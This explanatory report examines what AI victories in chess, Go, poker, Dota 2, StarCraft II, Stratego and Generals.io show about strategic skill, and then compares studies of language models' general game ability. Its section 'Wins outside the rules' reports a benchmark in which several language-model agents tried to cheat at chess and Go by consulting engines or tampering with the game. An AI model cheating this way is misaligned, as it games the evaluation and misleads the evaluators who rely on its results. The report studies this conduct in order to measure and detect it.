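AI systems have beaten leading human players at chess, Go, poker and several video games. But a system may win for reasons other than strategic skill. It may react faster, see more of the game or run on powerful hardware, or its opponent may have had no chance to practise against it. Researchers call such alternative causes confounders.

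### Chess, Go and poker

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. If two equally strong players play three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two. The 1997 match therefore showed that Deep Blue could compete with the world champion, but it was far too short to show that Deep Blue was the better player.

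IBM had an advantage in preparation. Its team included grandmasters, could study Kasparov's whole career, and could adjust Deep Blue between games, while Kasparov had seen none of the new version's games. He resigned the second game, though analysts soon found that he could probably have drawn it. He suspected that a human expert had intervened in Deep Blue's play, but no evidence of this has emerged.

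Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips. This speed can count as equipment or as skill, depending partly on how we define them, because a chess program chooses its moves by calculating ahead. Deep Blue might have lost without its special hardware, but programmers later found better ways to select lines of play and judge positions. In 2006 Deep Fritz used these methods to beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a personal computer that examined about 8 million positions a second.

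In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in Seoul. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four of the five games. Much stronger evidence came around the start of 2017, when an improved version won 60 online games in a row against professionals, which supports a win rate of at least 94 per cent in fast games.

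Lee had little to study except AlphaGo's games against the European champion five months earlier. AlphaGo also ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips, but DeepMind later showed that hardware was not the main source of strength in such programs. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used four chips and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee, under the same time limits.

An idea that people can use themselves does not depend on a machine's hardware, so its success is also good evidence of strategy. AlphaGo's moves are an example. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the project, on AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Go players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Silver says that such moves are now part of Go knowledge,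 and that professionals study the opening patterns AlphaGo Zero found.

In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals and won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. If the hands varied as much as in the earlier simulations of such games, that margin is about four times its standard error, even before accounting for the mirrored deals, which reduced the effect of luck.

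The professionals had 20 days to look for weaknesses, and they compared notes between sessions. Libratus also adapted, using a supercomputer each night to work out better replies to bet sizes the professionals had used often. The players had to concentrate through long days, while the program did not tire. Both sides started every hand with chips worth 200 big blinds, so the result is weak evidence about games in which the players' stacks grow and shrink. Dharna and colleagues mention one feature of Libratus's play that points to strategy, its aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which top players did not then use.

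### Games that reward speed

Chess, Go and poker players take turns, so quick reflexes don't help them. In Dota 2, a video game, two teams of five control characters and try to destroy each other's base in real time. In April 2019 the system OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also report a four-day public event in which OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which opponents abandoned the game, its win rate was still 99 per cent.

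The match between OpenAI Five and OG used a reduced version of Dota 2. Players could choose from 17 of the 117 heroes, and the organisers removed items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five had trained on this version, while OG's players had competed professionally in the full game.

OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and Berner and colleagues think they probably take longer during a game. The system also received all the information visible to its team at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it. Copies of one network controlled its five heroes and had nearly identical information, while human teammates have to tell each other what they see and intend. Berner and colleagues do not believe that the differences in what each side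 could observe significantly biased the comparison.

Earlier results suggest that fast reactions alone were not enough to beat professionals. In August 2018 OpenAI slowed the system's reactions from 80 to about 200 milliseconds and reported no visible change in its play. That month the system lost both its games against professional teams at The International, the game's world championship. From October to April it won all 12 of its listed games against professionals, with reactions about as fast as before. The rules and the game version changed in between, so this was not a controlled experiment. A later system called Rerun provides a cleaner comparison because it used the final version of OpenAI Five's set-up. It won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five, an advantage that must have come from better play. But neither comparison shows whether OpenAI Five could have beaten OG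 with slower reactions.

### AlphaStar and its changing interface

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army and commands dozens of units at once. DeepMind changed the conditions after complaints that the first matches were unfair, so AlphaStar is a useful case for separating the effects of speed and strategy.

| Version | What it could see | Opponents | Result |
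|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Everything visible to its side, all at once | Two professionals, TLO and MaNa | 10–0 |
| January 2019 | One screen at a time | MaNa | 0–1 |
| Summer 2019 | One screen at a time | Anonymous games on a public server | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

AlphaStar's first matches, against TLO and MaNa, used one map and one of the game's three races, the Protoss, which TLO did not normally play. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute to MaNa's 390, but it could still have had a speed advantage, because an average doesn't show short bursts and people's totals include many repeated clicks that achieve nothing. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 50 actions in any five seconds, but it could use all 50 within two seconds, a rate of 1,500 a minute, and aim each one precisely.

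In one game against MaNa, AlphaStar built a large army of Stalkers, units that can teleport short distances. MaNa had many Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar attacked from several sides at once and pulled damaged Stalkers out of danger one by one. Human experts would have called its choice of army a mistake. It probably would have been one for a human player, since Stalkers were a good choice only for a player that could control them so well.

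The January version of AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map, as a person does, and MaNa beat it. He kept threatening its base with a small force, and its army kept turning back to deal with him. The earlier wins may have depended on the wider view, but this version could also have lost because DeepMind had trained it for only seven days, because MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar, or by chance, since they played only one game.

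For the public games, DeepMind kept the camera and cut the limit to 22 actions in five seconds, not counting duplicates. It trained new versions under these conditions for all three races. This is fairer than slowing down a finished program, which would still choose armies that only a faster player could control. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with every race, so play at that level did not require very fast control of units. The evidence does not show that the restricted version could beat the best professionals, and opponents could not prepare for it because it played anonymously.

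### Ways to separate strategy from other advantages

A computer and a person can play by the same rules and still compete under different conditions. With two hours each on the clock, a computer can examine billions of positions, far more than a person can. Evaluators can reduce the differences by giving both sides the same view of the game and the same limit on actions, but they can't make a person calculate like a computer. They can instead vary one advantage at a time and measure how much the result changes.

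Computing power is easy to vary, so we can test whether it explains an AI's wins. By the estimates in the Go attack study, KataGo overtakes the best humans when it examines only about 128 positions per move, so most of its advantage over people does not come from enormous searches. Hardware would be a better explanation if a program beat people only when it ran on a supercomputer.

Swapping sides, as in mirrored poker deals, removes advantages built into the game. Teams in Dota 2 choose their heroes before play starts, so one team can begin with an advantage. In two games in January 2019, OpenAI Five and the professional team SG Esports used the same heroes, and OpenAI Five won both.

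A handicap tests whether a player's lead can outweigh a known disadvantage. Before the Seoul match, DeepMind gave three other Go programs four free moves at the start of each game, and AlphaGo still won at least 77 per cent of its games against each program. A lead that large is unlikely to come from a small difference in conditions. But a handicap does not remove an advantage in speed, so a faster player might overcome it through speed alone.

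Analysts can review a game move by move to find where one side gained its lead. In chess, a stronger program can grade every move. In a real-time game, analysts can check whether a team gained its lead in fights decided by split-second reactions or through decisions made minutes earlier. Games with hidden information are harder to analyse, because a bluff that loses money on one hand may still be part of a good strategy. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that the value of a decision in these games depends partly on what the player would have done if they had held different hidden information.

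### A long match at Stratego

Sokota and colleagues tested their own program, Ataraxos, at Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players take turns, so reflexes don't matter. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost one and drew four, an 85 per cent win rate if each draw counts as half a win.

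The conditions favoured Niemeijer in some ways. The games were spread over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare, and he knew Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, which gave him a reason to keep trying. If wins and losses were equally likely, 15 or more wins in 16 decisive games would occur about once in 3,900 matches. Sokota and colleagues warn that this calculation treats the games as independent, although Niemeijer was changing his approach during the match.

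A single opponent's style could have suited the program unusually well, so Ataraxos also played attendees at the 2025 world championship, winning 38 of 40 games. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, it won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions.

The same win rate can mean much less against other opponents. DeepNash, an earlier program from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 online games against people, or 84 per cent, according to The Decoder. De Boer predicted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that it would do very well at the world championship, though he co-wrote the paper. Sokota and colleagues say that the best humans were stronger than any program until Ataraxos. The two programs' win rates are almost identical, but only Ataraxos achieved its rate in a long series against the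 most successful player in the game's history.

Ataraxos probably had a memory advantage over Niemeijer. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists memory among the skills Stratego requires, along with deduction and bluffing. A player has to remember which enemy pieces have moved and which have been revealed, and a computer can store this without error. Evaluators could measure the effect of this advantage by giving the human player an automatic record of the same facts. A 20-game series is also too short to rule out hidden weaknesses in Ataraxos like those people later exploited in Go programs.

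### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered their agent in the game's public rankings for two months, rather than in a single match against one champion under conditions that the organisers choose. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They see only the squares near their own territory, plus a scoreboard with both sides' total land and army.

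The agent used two accounts from April to June 2026 and did not learn during that time. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5 per cent), and about 70 per cent of its games against people in the top rating band. It ranked first in all ten of the site's weekly standings that overlapped the period. Straka and colleagues treat these standings as one continuous record because each week's ratings carry over results from earlier weeks.

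The site's own ratings depend on a measure of uncertainty that it does not publish, so Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's rating from an equal start. They used the ladder's 173,776 ranked games from the two months and merged accounts that they had confirmed belonged to the same person. The agent came first under Elo with each of three values of K, and under OpenSkill, a system that also tracks uncertainty, with each of three settings.

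To see how much the Elo leads depended on luck, the researchers recalculated the ratings 20,000 times, each time using 62 days drawn at random from the 62-day period, with repeats allowed. OpenSkill estimates the uncertainty directly. The table gives the resulting chance that some other player would rate at least as high as the agent.

| Rating system | Agent's lead | Among all players | Among players with at least 100 games |
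|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, K = 10 | 154 points | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Elo, K = 20 | 137 points | 6% | 3% |
| Elo, K = 40 | 156 points | 25% | 11% |
| OpenSkill | 8.8 to 13.2 points on its own scale | not given | 0.7% to 2.3% |

With K at 40, a rating mostly reflects a player's last ten games or so, so someone on a good run can overtake a stronger player. A lower K is better for an agent that doesn't change. The 100-game minimum is also reasonable, but Straka and colleagues acknowledge that they chose such limits after the fact, so the smaller percentages in the last column should be read with some caution. The assumption about inactive players matters even more. When Straka and colleagues let OpenSkill's uncertainty grow while players were inactive, the agent stayed first, but the probability that it was the strongest player with at least 100 games fell from about 98 per cent to between 65 and 72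 per cent.

Straka and colleagues also looked separately at the agent's games against the two highest-rated humans. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player ever, 189–67. It beat shimatetsu 32–18, a score that an equal player would match or exceed about 3 per cent of the time. That record includes eight games from September, after the main two months, of which the agent won seven. Within the two months the score was 25–17, which an equal player would match or exceed about 14 per cent of the time. Unless the researchers had fixed the final date beforehand, the 3 per cent figure overstates the evidence that the agent is better than shimatetsu.

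Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman because it was first in every weekly standing and under every recalculated rating, won most of its games against every rating band, and was significantly ahead of each of the two top humans. Their definition covers only one-against-one games on the public ladder at its normal speed, which leaves out the team and free-for-all versions of Generals.io and a determined search for the agent's weaknesses. Mithraaaa had plenty of chances to learn how to beat the agent, though, and won only 65 of their 249 games in the two months.

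The design also limits both sides to one move per half-second turn, so the agent could not use bursts of actions like AlphaStar's. It ran on a laptop without a graphics processor, which rules out exceptional hardware as an explanation. But it needed only about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, while a person has to look, think and act within the half second. It also received a record of the enemy armies it had seen and the opponent's totals over the last 512 turns.

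Machine speed alone is not enough to reach first place on the ladder. Two older programs, Human.exe and zero v3, also play at machine speed, but the higher-ranked of them, zero v3, only reached the top 25. The new agent beat Human.exe 13–0 and zero v3 22–1, and a connection failure caused its one loss. Speed may still account for part of the agent's lead over people. A series against the same two humans with turns of several seconds would help to measure how much.

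### Wins outside the rules

An agent can also win by getting outside help or tampering with the game. This matters more for language-model agents than for Deep Blue, because evaluators often give these agents access to files and other software while they play.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents try to cheat in ten kinds of work, including board games. Agents were told they were in a tournament to evaluate their playing ability. They had to win from favourable positions, 30 in chess and 20 in Go, and had an opportunity to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to cheat. GPT-6 Astra tried in 25 per cent of its attempts at the tasks, GPT-6 Sol in 82 per cent, and Grok 4.7 in all of them. These figures include failed attempts to cheat, so they are not the share of wins that each agent obtained by cheating.

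Phan and colleagues did not expressly forbid help from a chess or Go engine, so one could object that the agents were told to win and did what they could. Phan and colleagues reply that the purpose of the task made the rule clear, just as a job applicant knows not to hand in someone else's work even if the interviewer has not said so. The objection has some force when the task is confusing. In a rerun of another researcher's chess test, the original instructions said the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent could do unaided. GPT-6 Astra sought help in 90 per cent of 20 games. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to playing "with other players", the figure fell to 15 per cent.

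Explicitly telling agents not to cheat also worked for some of them. With that instruction, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never tried to cheat in the chess task, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still tried in 87 per cent of cases. Cheating rates varied with the software used to run the agent too. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's software for Muse Spark 1.3 with a general-purpose alternative, its cheating rate in the board games rose from 50 to 94 per cent.

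An agent that wins a chess game with outside help has shown that it can find and use that help, which takes some capability. But the moves may come from a much stronger program, and the win is no evidence that the agent could have found them itself. A win by altering the game is also no evidence that the agent plays well. Evaluators who look only at the score may rank a mediocre player that cheats above a better one that plays fairly. They can detect many such cases by keeping a full record of what each agent does during the game, including actions that are not moves. Counting the game as a loss is a suitable penalty in a tournament, but for estimating playing strength it is better to void the game and replay it without access to help, because the agent might have won fairly.

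## Does success in games show general strategic ability?

Deep Blue could play only chess, so its win over Kasparov was no evidence of skill at other games. Language models can attempt any game that someone can describe in words, so evaluators can test whether the same model does well in several games. If it does, it may have general strategic ability, meaning strategic skill that carries over to many games, including unfamiliar ones. Two studies from 2026 looked for this ability. One found that rankings change from game to game, while the other found that a single ranking predicts results across dozens of games.

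### Three games and three rankings

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, run a platform called Game Arena. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the platform uses chess to test reasoning and planning, poker to test the handling of risk, and the party game Werewolf to test whether a model can tell who is lying. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran full contests in all three among leading models from five developers, as of February 2026. In each game, every model played every other under the same conditions, through text and without software tools.

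In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, half with each colour. Each rating therefore has a margin of error of roughly 100 points. Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, describes a plan for more than a hundred matches per pair, which would have narrowed the margin.

In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, using 10,000 mirrored deals. The hands were split into episodes of 100. During an episode, each model could read the full history of earlier hands, including the cards its opponent had folded, so it had a chance to learn how the opponent played.

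Werewolf has eight players with secret roles. Two are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim every night. The other six discuss their suspicions by day and vote to expel someone. One of the six, the seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the doctor, can protect a player. The study covers about 31,500 games. A model's chance of winning depends partly on its role, so the ratings compare models role by role and give more weight to the roles that best separate the models.

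Eight models played all three games.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Place in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4 |
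| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, which GPT-5.2 won easily. The 95 per cent intervals for their poker results were −19 to −11 for Gemini and 40 to 54 for GPT-5.2. Their chess ratings imply that Gemini would score 90 per cent against GPT-5.2. Before the poker leaderboard came out, The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the two Gemini models led all the rankings. That was true of chess and Werewolf but did not predict the poker results.

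Among these eight models, the rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. These figures are rough because there are so few models. The true correlation between chess and poker could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.7. Adding two models that did not play Werewolf, o3 and DeepSeek V3.2, raises the chess-poker estimate to 0.16.

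The ranking of models within each game is more reliable. In the main chess contest, the models kept choosing the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second contest from 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed, except that the two Gemini models swapped places. In Werewolf, the full results contain no cycles, although random samples of 1,000 games contained an average of about two each.

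Google's models led two of the three games on a platform that Google helps to run. The rules decide who wins, and the game records are public, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely. But the designers adjusted the Werewolf rules using games in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats. Villagers won 73 per cent of these games under the usual rules and 57 per cent under the new ones. The new rules may unintentionally suit that model's way of playing.

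### Why the last-placed poker model beat the chess leader

GPT-5 mini came last at poker by a wide margin, yet it won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It lost clearly to the other seven models. (These percentages count matches, whatever the number of chips won.)

The models' betting habits suggest an explanation. When GPT-5 mini acted first, it raised with 98 per cent of its hands. Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded to 44 per cent of opening raises, more than any other model, so GPT-5 mini could win many small pots from it uncontested. GPT-5.2 folded to only 8 per cent. Against GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini therefore had to play on with weak cards, and it played badly after the opening bets.

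Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think that Gemini's cautious play probably accounts for much of its overall loss. Poker players generally consider such caution a mistake in two-player games. Gemini may therefore have ranked low because of one bad habit that better instructions might have corrected, rather than an inability to reason about risk. A habit can also raise a model's rank, as truthful bidding did for the small Granite model in the Vickrey auction.

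Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the models differ sharply in strength within each game but that this strength is "not consistent across games". The study shows this for three games, but it can't show whether the differences come from separate strategic skills, habits like Gemini's, or other demands of each game.

### Fifty unfamiliar games

A model may also do well at chess or poker because its training data contained a lot of writing about them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by generating new games. Its program combines betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to look at hidden cards into two-player card games, and writes a rulebook for each. It rejects games that run too long, strongly favour one seat, or contain rules that almost never apply. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers chose 50 that differed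 widely.

One of the 50 games uses eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three chips into the pot. Between two betting rounds, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent risk of having to pay a chip. At the end, the player with the higher total wins. A pair of jacks adds three points to the total, and each king subtracts three. No model can have memorised how to play this game, but it can still use what it knows about poker. Shadarevian and colleagues want their test to include this kind of transfer.

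Twelve models played over 40,000 matches. Each match was a single deal, mirrored in a second match. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know who they were playing. Nine models played in April and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September and met only three to five opponents each, so their ratings are less certain.

The ratings resemble Bradley-Terry ratings but predict chips instead of wins. If A's strength is 0.6 and B's is −0.5, A should finish a deal 1.1 chips ahead of B on average. GPT-6 Astra had the highest strength, at 0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, at −2.56.

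### General and game-specific strength

Shadarevian and colleagues also estimated each model's strength in each of the 50 games and divided it into two parts:

strength in one game = average strength across games + game-specific difference

GPT-6 Astra's strength averaged about 0.7, but it was −0.95 in one three-card game, a game-specific difference of about −1.7. The game records show that Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy, which sometimes bluffs with a jack. Llama called every bluff when it held the queen, and Astra lost six chips each time. The poor result came partly from sound play against an opponent that did not fold.

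The researchers calculated the variance of general strength and of game-specific strength across all models and games, and subtracted from each the amount they would expect from luck. General strength had a variance of 0.76 and game-specific strength a variance of 0.26, so about three-quarters of the remaining variation was general. The ratio of game-specific to general variance was 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.20 to 0.54. Before the correction for luck, the ratio was 0.62.

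Much of this depends on Llama, which was far weaker than the rest. Without Llama, the ratio rises to 0.65 (interval 0.14 to 1.31). The general part then accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation, but the true share could be from 43 to 88 per cent.

Some of the game-specific variation does not affect the order of the models. Suppose A leads B by one chip in an easy game and by five in a hard one. A's average lead is three, so the calculation counts the two-chip difference from that average in each game as game-specific, even though A is better at both. Similarly, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips across all games and 5.6 in the eight hardest. Part of the increase came from larger stakes, but after adjusting for them, the gap in the hardest games was still 1.35 times the gap across all games.

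The models differed most in games with high "temporal contingency", where how two actions compare depends heavily on hidden cards and what happens later in the deal.

### Testing the ranking on other games

A general ability should also help in games outside the original set. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this on several new collections.

| New games | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
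|---|---|
| Ten more games from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Three specially built card games | 0.66, 0.84 and 0.88 |
| A board game with hidden areas | 0.79 |
| A repeated market | 0.78 |
| A contract negotiation | 0.82 |
| The last six games combined | 0.95 |

The researchers fixed their predictions for the first row before any model played. The market and the negotiation are general-sum games, in which both sides can gain. Higher-rated models earned more for themselves in the negotiation, but the total value the two sides created correlated less strongly with the ranking, at 0.54.

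The single-game correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because five of the ten models in the last six games were much stronger than the others. A test that ranked those five above the others but ordered each group at random would still correlate with the original ranking at 0.76 on average. The combined figure of 0.95 is better evidence, since it requires some agreement within the groups too.

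A more basic objection is that the strongest models may simply be better at everything. To test this, the researchers controlled for the Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on public votes. They used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree after removing what a third can predict:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) ÷ √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

Here A is the original ranking, B is the ranking on the six new games, and C is the ranking by votes. A and B correlate at 0.95, and each correlates with C at about 0.72. The formula gives 0.90, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.34 to 1.00. The interval is wide because only ten models took part. The researchers had planned this test for the three games complete at the time, and it gave 0.98 for those games. They added the six-game version afterwards.

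This makes it unlikely that the games merely reproduce the voters' preferences. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a broader general ability explains success in the games, because votes measure which answers people like. GPT-6 Astra came first in the original games but only fifth of eleven by votes. If success in the games depends on general careful reasoning, which mathematics and programming also require, controlling for votes would not reveal it. Controlling for a combined score on difficult mathematics and programming tests would be more informative.

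### How both results can hold

The two studies had no models in common. Shadarevian and colleagues included a wide range, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, while Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues included only leading models. Rankings agree more when the models differ widely in ability. For example, running speed would predict football results well in a match between professionals and pensioners, but much less well among professionals alone.

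The same effect appears within the GENSTRAT results. For the five strongest models, the original ranking has an average correlation of 0.37 with the rankings on the six new games. The correlation is 0.70 in one card game and −0.40 in the board game. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first of the ten models in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. Each correlation is very uncertain because it is based on five models, but together they are closer to the Game Arena results than the combined figure of 0.95 is.

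The GENSTRAT games are also more alike than chess, poker and Werewolf are. The original 50 all have two players, hidden cards, chips, a written rulebook and a list of permitted actions. Models playing chess had to track the board from text without a list of legal moves, and the weaker ones often proposed illegal moves. Werewolf requires persuasion. The six new GENSTRAT games covered more kinds of decision, but they ran on the same software and came with similar rulebooks.

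Part of the common factor may be the ability to follow long instructions. Rulebooks for the 50 games ranged from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. Llama did worse in games with more possible situations, losing 0.51 chips of strength for each standard deviation increase on that measure. Controlling for rulebook length reduced the loss to 0.20 chips.

The variance ratio allows a rough comparison of the two studies. If game-specific strengths are unrelated to one another, the expected correlation between two games is

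1 ÷ (1 + ratio)

Without Llama, the ratio is 0.65, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. If the correlation between chess and poker were also 0.6, a sample of ten models would show a correlation as low as Game Arena's 0.16 a little under 10% of the time. So the Game Arena result could be due to chance, but chess and poker are probably less closely related than two GENSTRAT games.

The studies also gave models different opportunities to adapt to an opponent. In Game Arena's poker, a model could study up to 99 earlier hands. In GENSTRAT, a model had to judge its opponent from a few actions in one deal, and reasoning about the opponent did not lead to better results. Shadarevian and colleagues tested adaptation further by having models play against fixed strategies written as programs. Seeing the opponent's program improved a model's margin by an average of 0.72 chips per game (interval 0.19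 to 1.30). In five games with exact solutions, GPT-5.4 exploited these programs almost perfectly when it could see them. When it could not, it scored 0.81, where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 is the best. Working out an opponent's habits over many hands may be a partly separate skill that the GENSTRAT ranking would not measure.

Together, the results support a general component of strategic skill, at least in games with clear written rules and few moves. It separates strong models from weak ones better than it ranks the strongest. A chess rating would be a poor guide for choosing between two leading models to negotiate contracts, and an average over many negotiation games would be much better.

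### Stakes, open rules and adversaries

Neither study tests how models play when a mistake has lasting consequences. In Game Arena's poker, both players get a full stack of chips before every hand, so a model can't go broke. Shadarevian and colleagues rejected games in which random players averaged more than ten moves each, and no real money was at stake. A business negotiation can last for months, and a concession in the first week may limit what a negotiator can do in the tenth.

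Games also have fixed rules. Werewolf players can say almost anything, but they can't add a player or change how the vote works. In a real negotiation, one side can propose a new term, bring in another buyer, go to court, or walk away and return later. Strategic skill includes noticing such options, and a game with a fixed set of actions can't measure that.

In both studies, the opponents were other models or fixed programs, and nobody trained an attacker to look for a particular model's weaknesses, the way Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Shadarevian and colleagues come closest to such a test. In the games they could solve, they looked at situations where the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random between actions. The models did not randomise in the right proportions, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer. The researchers calculated that an ideal opponent could gain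 only 0.02 chips per deal from this against GPT-6 Astra, and 0.13 against the weakest models. But they assumed that the models play perfectly in all other situations, and they left out the hardest games, which are too large to solve.

Poker Arena, a tournament announced by dev.fun (2026), has a $50,000 prize fund and a final against the professional poker player Tom Dwan. Developers in its main contest can give their agents memory and poker-solving software, so a good result there would reflect the whole agent and not just the language model.

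### Where newer models stand

Rankings like these go out of date quickly. According to Chessdom, OpenAI's o3 won Game Arena's first chess exhibition, in a field that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 316 points ahead of o3, which implies a win rate of 86 per cent. The models in the Game Arena study also have successors, so its poker ranking is better evidence that rankings can differ between games than of which developer's model is best now.

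GPT-6 Astra, one of the newer models in GENSTRAT, came first in four of the six new games and second in the other two. In the original 50 games, however, its lead over the older GPT-5.4 (0.72 to 0.64) was well within the margin of error.

One reason is that the best models already play the easier games almost perfectly. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, and the leading models broke even against the equilibrium strategy in them. Breaking even is a weak test, because a player can make some mistakes against an equilibrium strategy without losing anything, as against the random rock-paper-scissors player. The researchers therefore checked individual decisions in 24 of the games, counting how often a model chose an action that would lose it nothing if the rest of the deal followed the equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra did so 99 per cent of the time, and almost as often in the hardest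 third of these games, where most of the other leading models fell to between 87 and 95 per cent. Astra's decisions therefore distinguished it from its rivals more clearly than its winnings did.

Newer models also score at or near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98. These scores are evidence that the models can learn unfamiliar rules, which Game Arena and GENSTRAT hardly test because they explain the rules in advance. But the puzzles have no opponents, so even a perfect score is weak evidence about how a model would play poker or negotiate.

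## What does a result show when a player forfeits, crashes or plays erratically?

In a chess game, a language model may keep proposing illegal moves, write its move in a form that the software can't read, or take too long to answer. Contests often count all of these as losses, even without a checkmate. The win rate then depends on both how often a model completes a valid game and how often it wins the games it completes.

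The first quantity is the main part of reliability, which is how consistently a player completes valid games at its usual standard, without forfeits, crashes or erratic play. The second is proficiency, which is how well a player does in the games it completes validly.

### Completing games and winning them

If the opponents never fail and forfeits count as losses, then

win rate = share of games completed × win rate in completed games

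Suppose two models play the same opponents. Model X completes 60 per cent of its games and wins 90 per cent of those, so its win rate over all games is 54 per cent. Model Y completes every game and wins 55 per cent. Their win rates are almost identical, but X seems to be a much better player. In completed games, X leads the opponents by 382 Elo points and Y leads them by 35. Y is still the safer choice for anyone who needs the game finished.

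X could also gain more than Y from a better harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, takes its move and enforces the rules. If a clearer prompt raised X's completion rate to 95 per cent, and X still won 90 per cent of completed games, its overall win rate would rise to 85.5 per cent. Y already completes every game, so a better harness couldn't raise its win rate this way.

This comparison assumes that X's unfinished games resemble its finished ones, but X may fail mostly in long, difficult games that it would have lost anyway. With perfect reliability, its win rate would be between 54 per cent, if it lost all the unfinished games, and 94 per cent, if it won them all. Evaluators can narrow this range by checking whether X was ahead when it failed.

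Small failure rates add up over a game. A model that completes 60 per cent of its 40-move games fails on only about 1.3 per cent of its moves. The rule for retries can matter even more. Suppose a model's answers are invalid at random one time in ten. If the first invalid answer loses the game, the model will complete about 1.5 per cent of its 40-move games, but with three attempts at each move it will complete 96 per cent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues allowed a few retries in Game Arena, and some contests allow none, so completion rates from different contests aren't directly comparable.

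### Fitting the two separately

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* (2025) uses one part of its statistical model to predict whether a match will end prematurely, for example through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and another to predict a win, draw or loss if it doesn't. The data come from *TextArena* (2025), a platform on which language models and people play text-based games online, and cover 57 models, 30 two-player games and about 38,000 matches.

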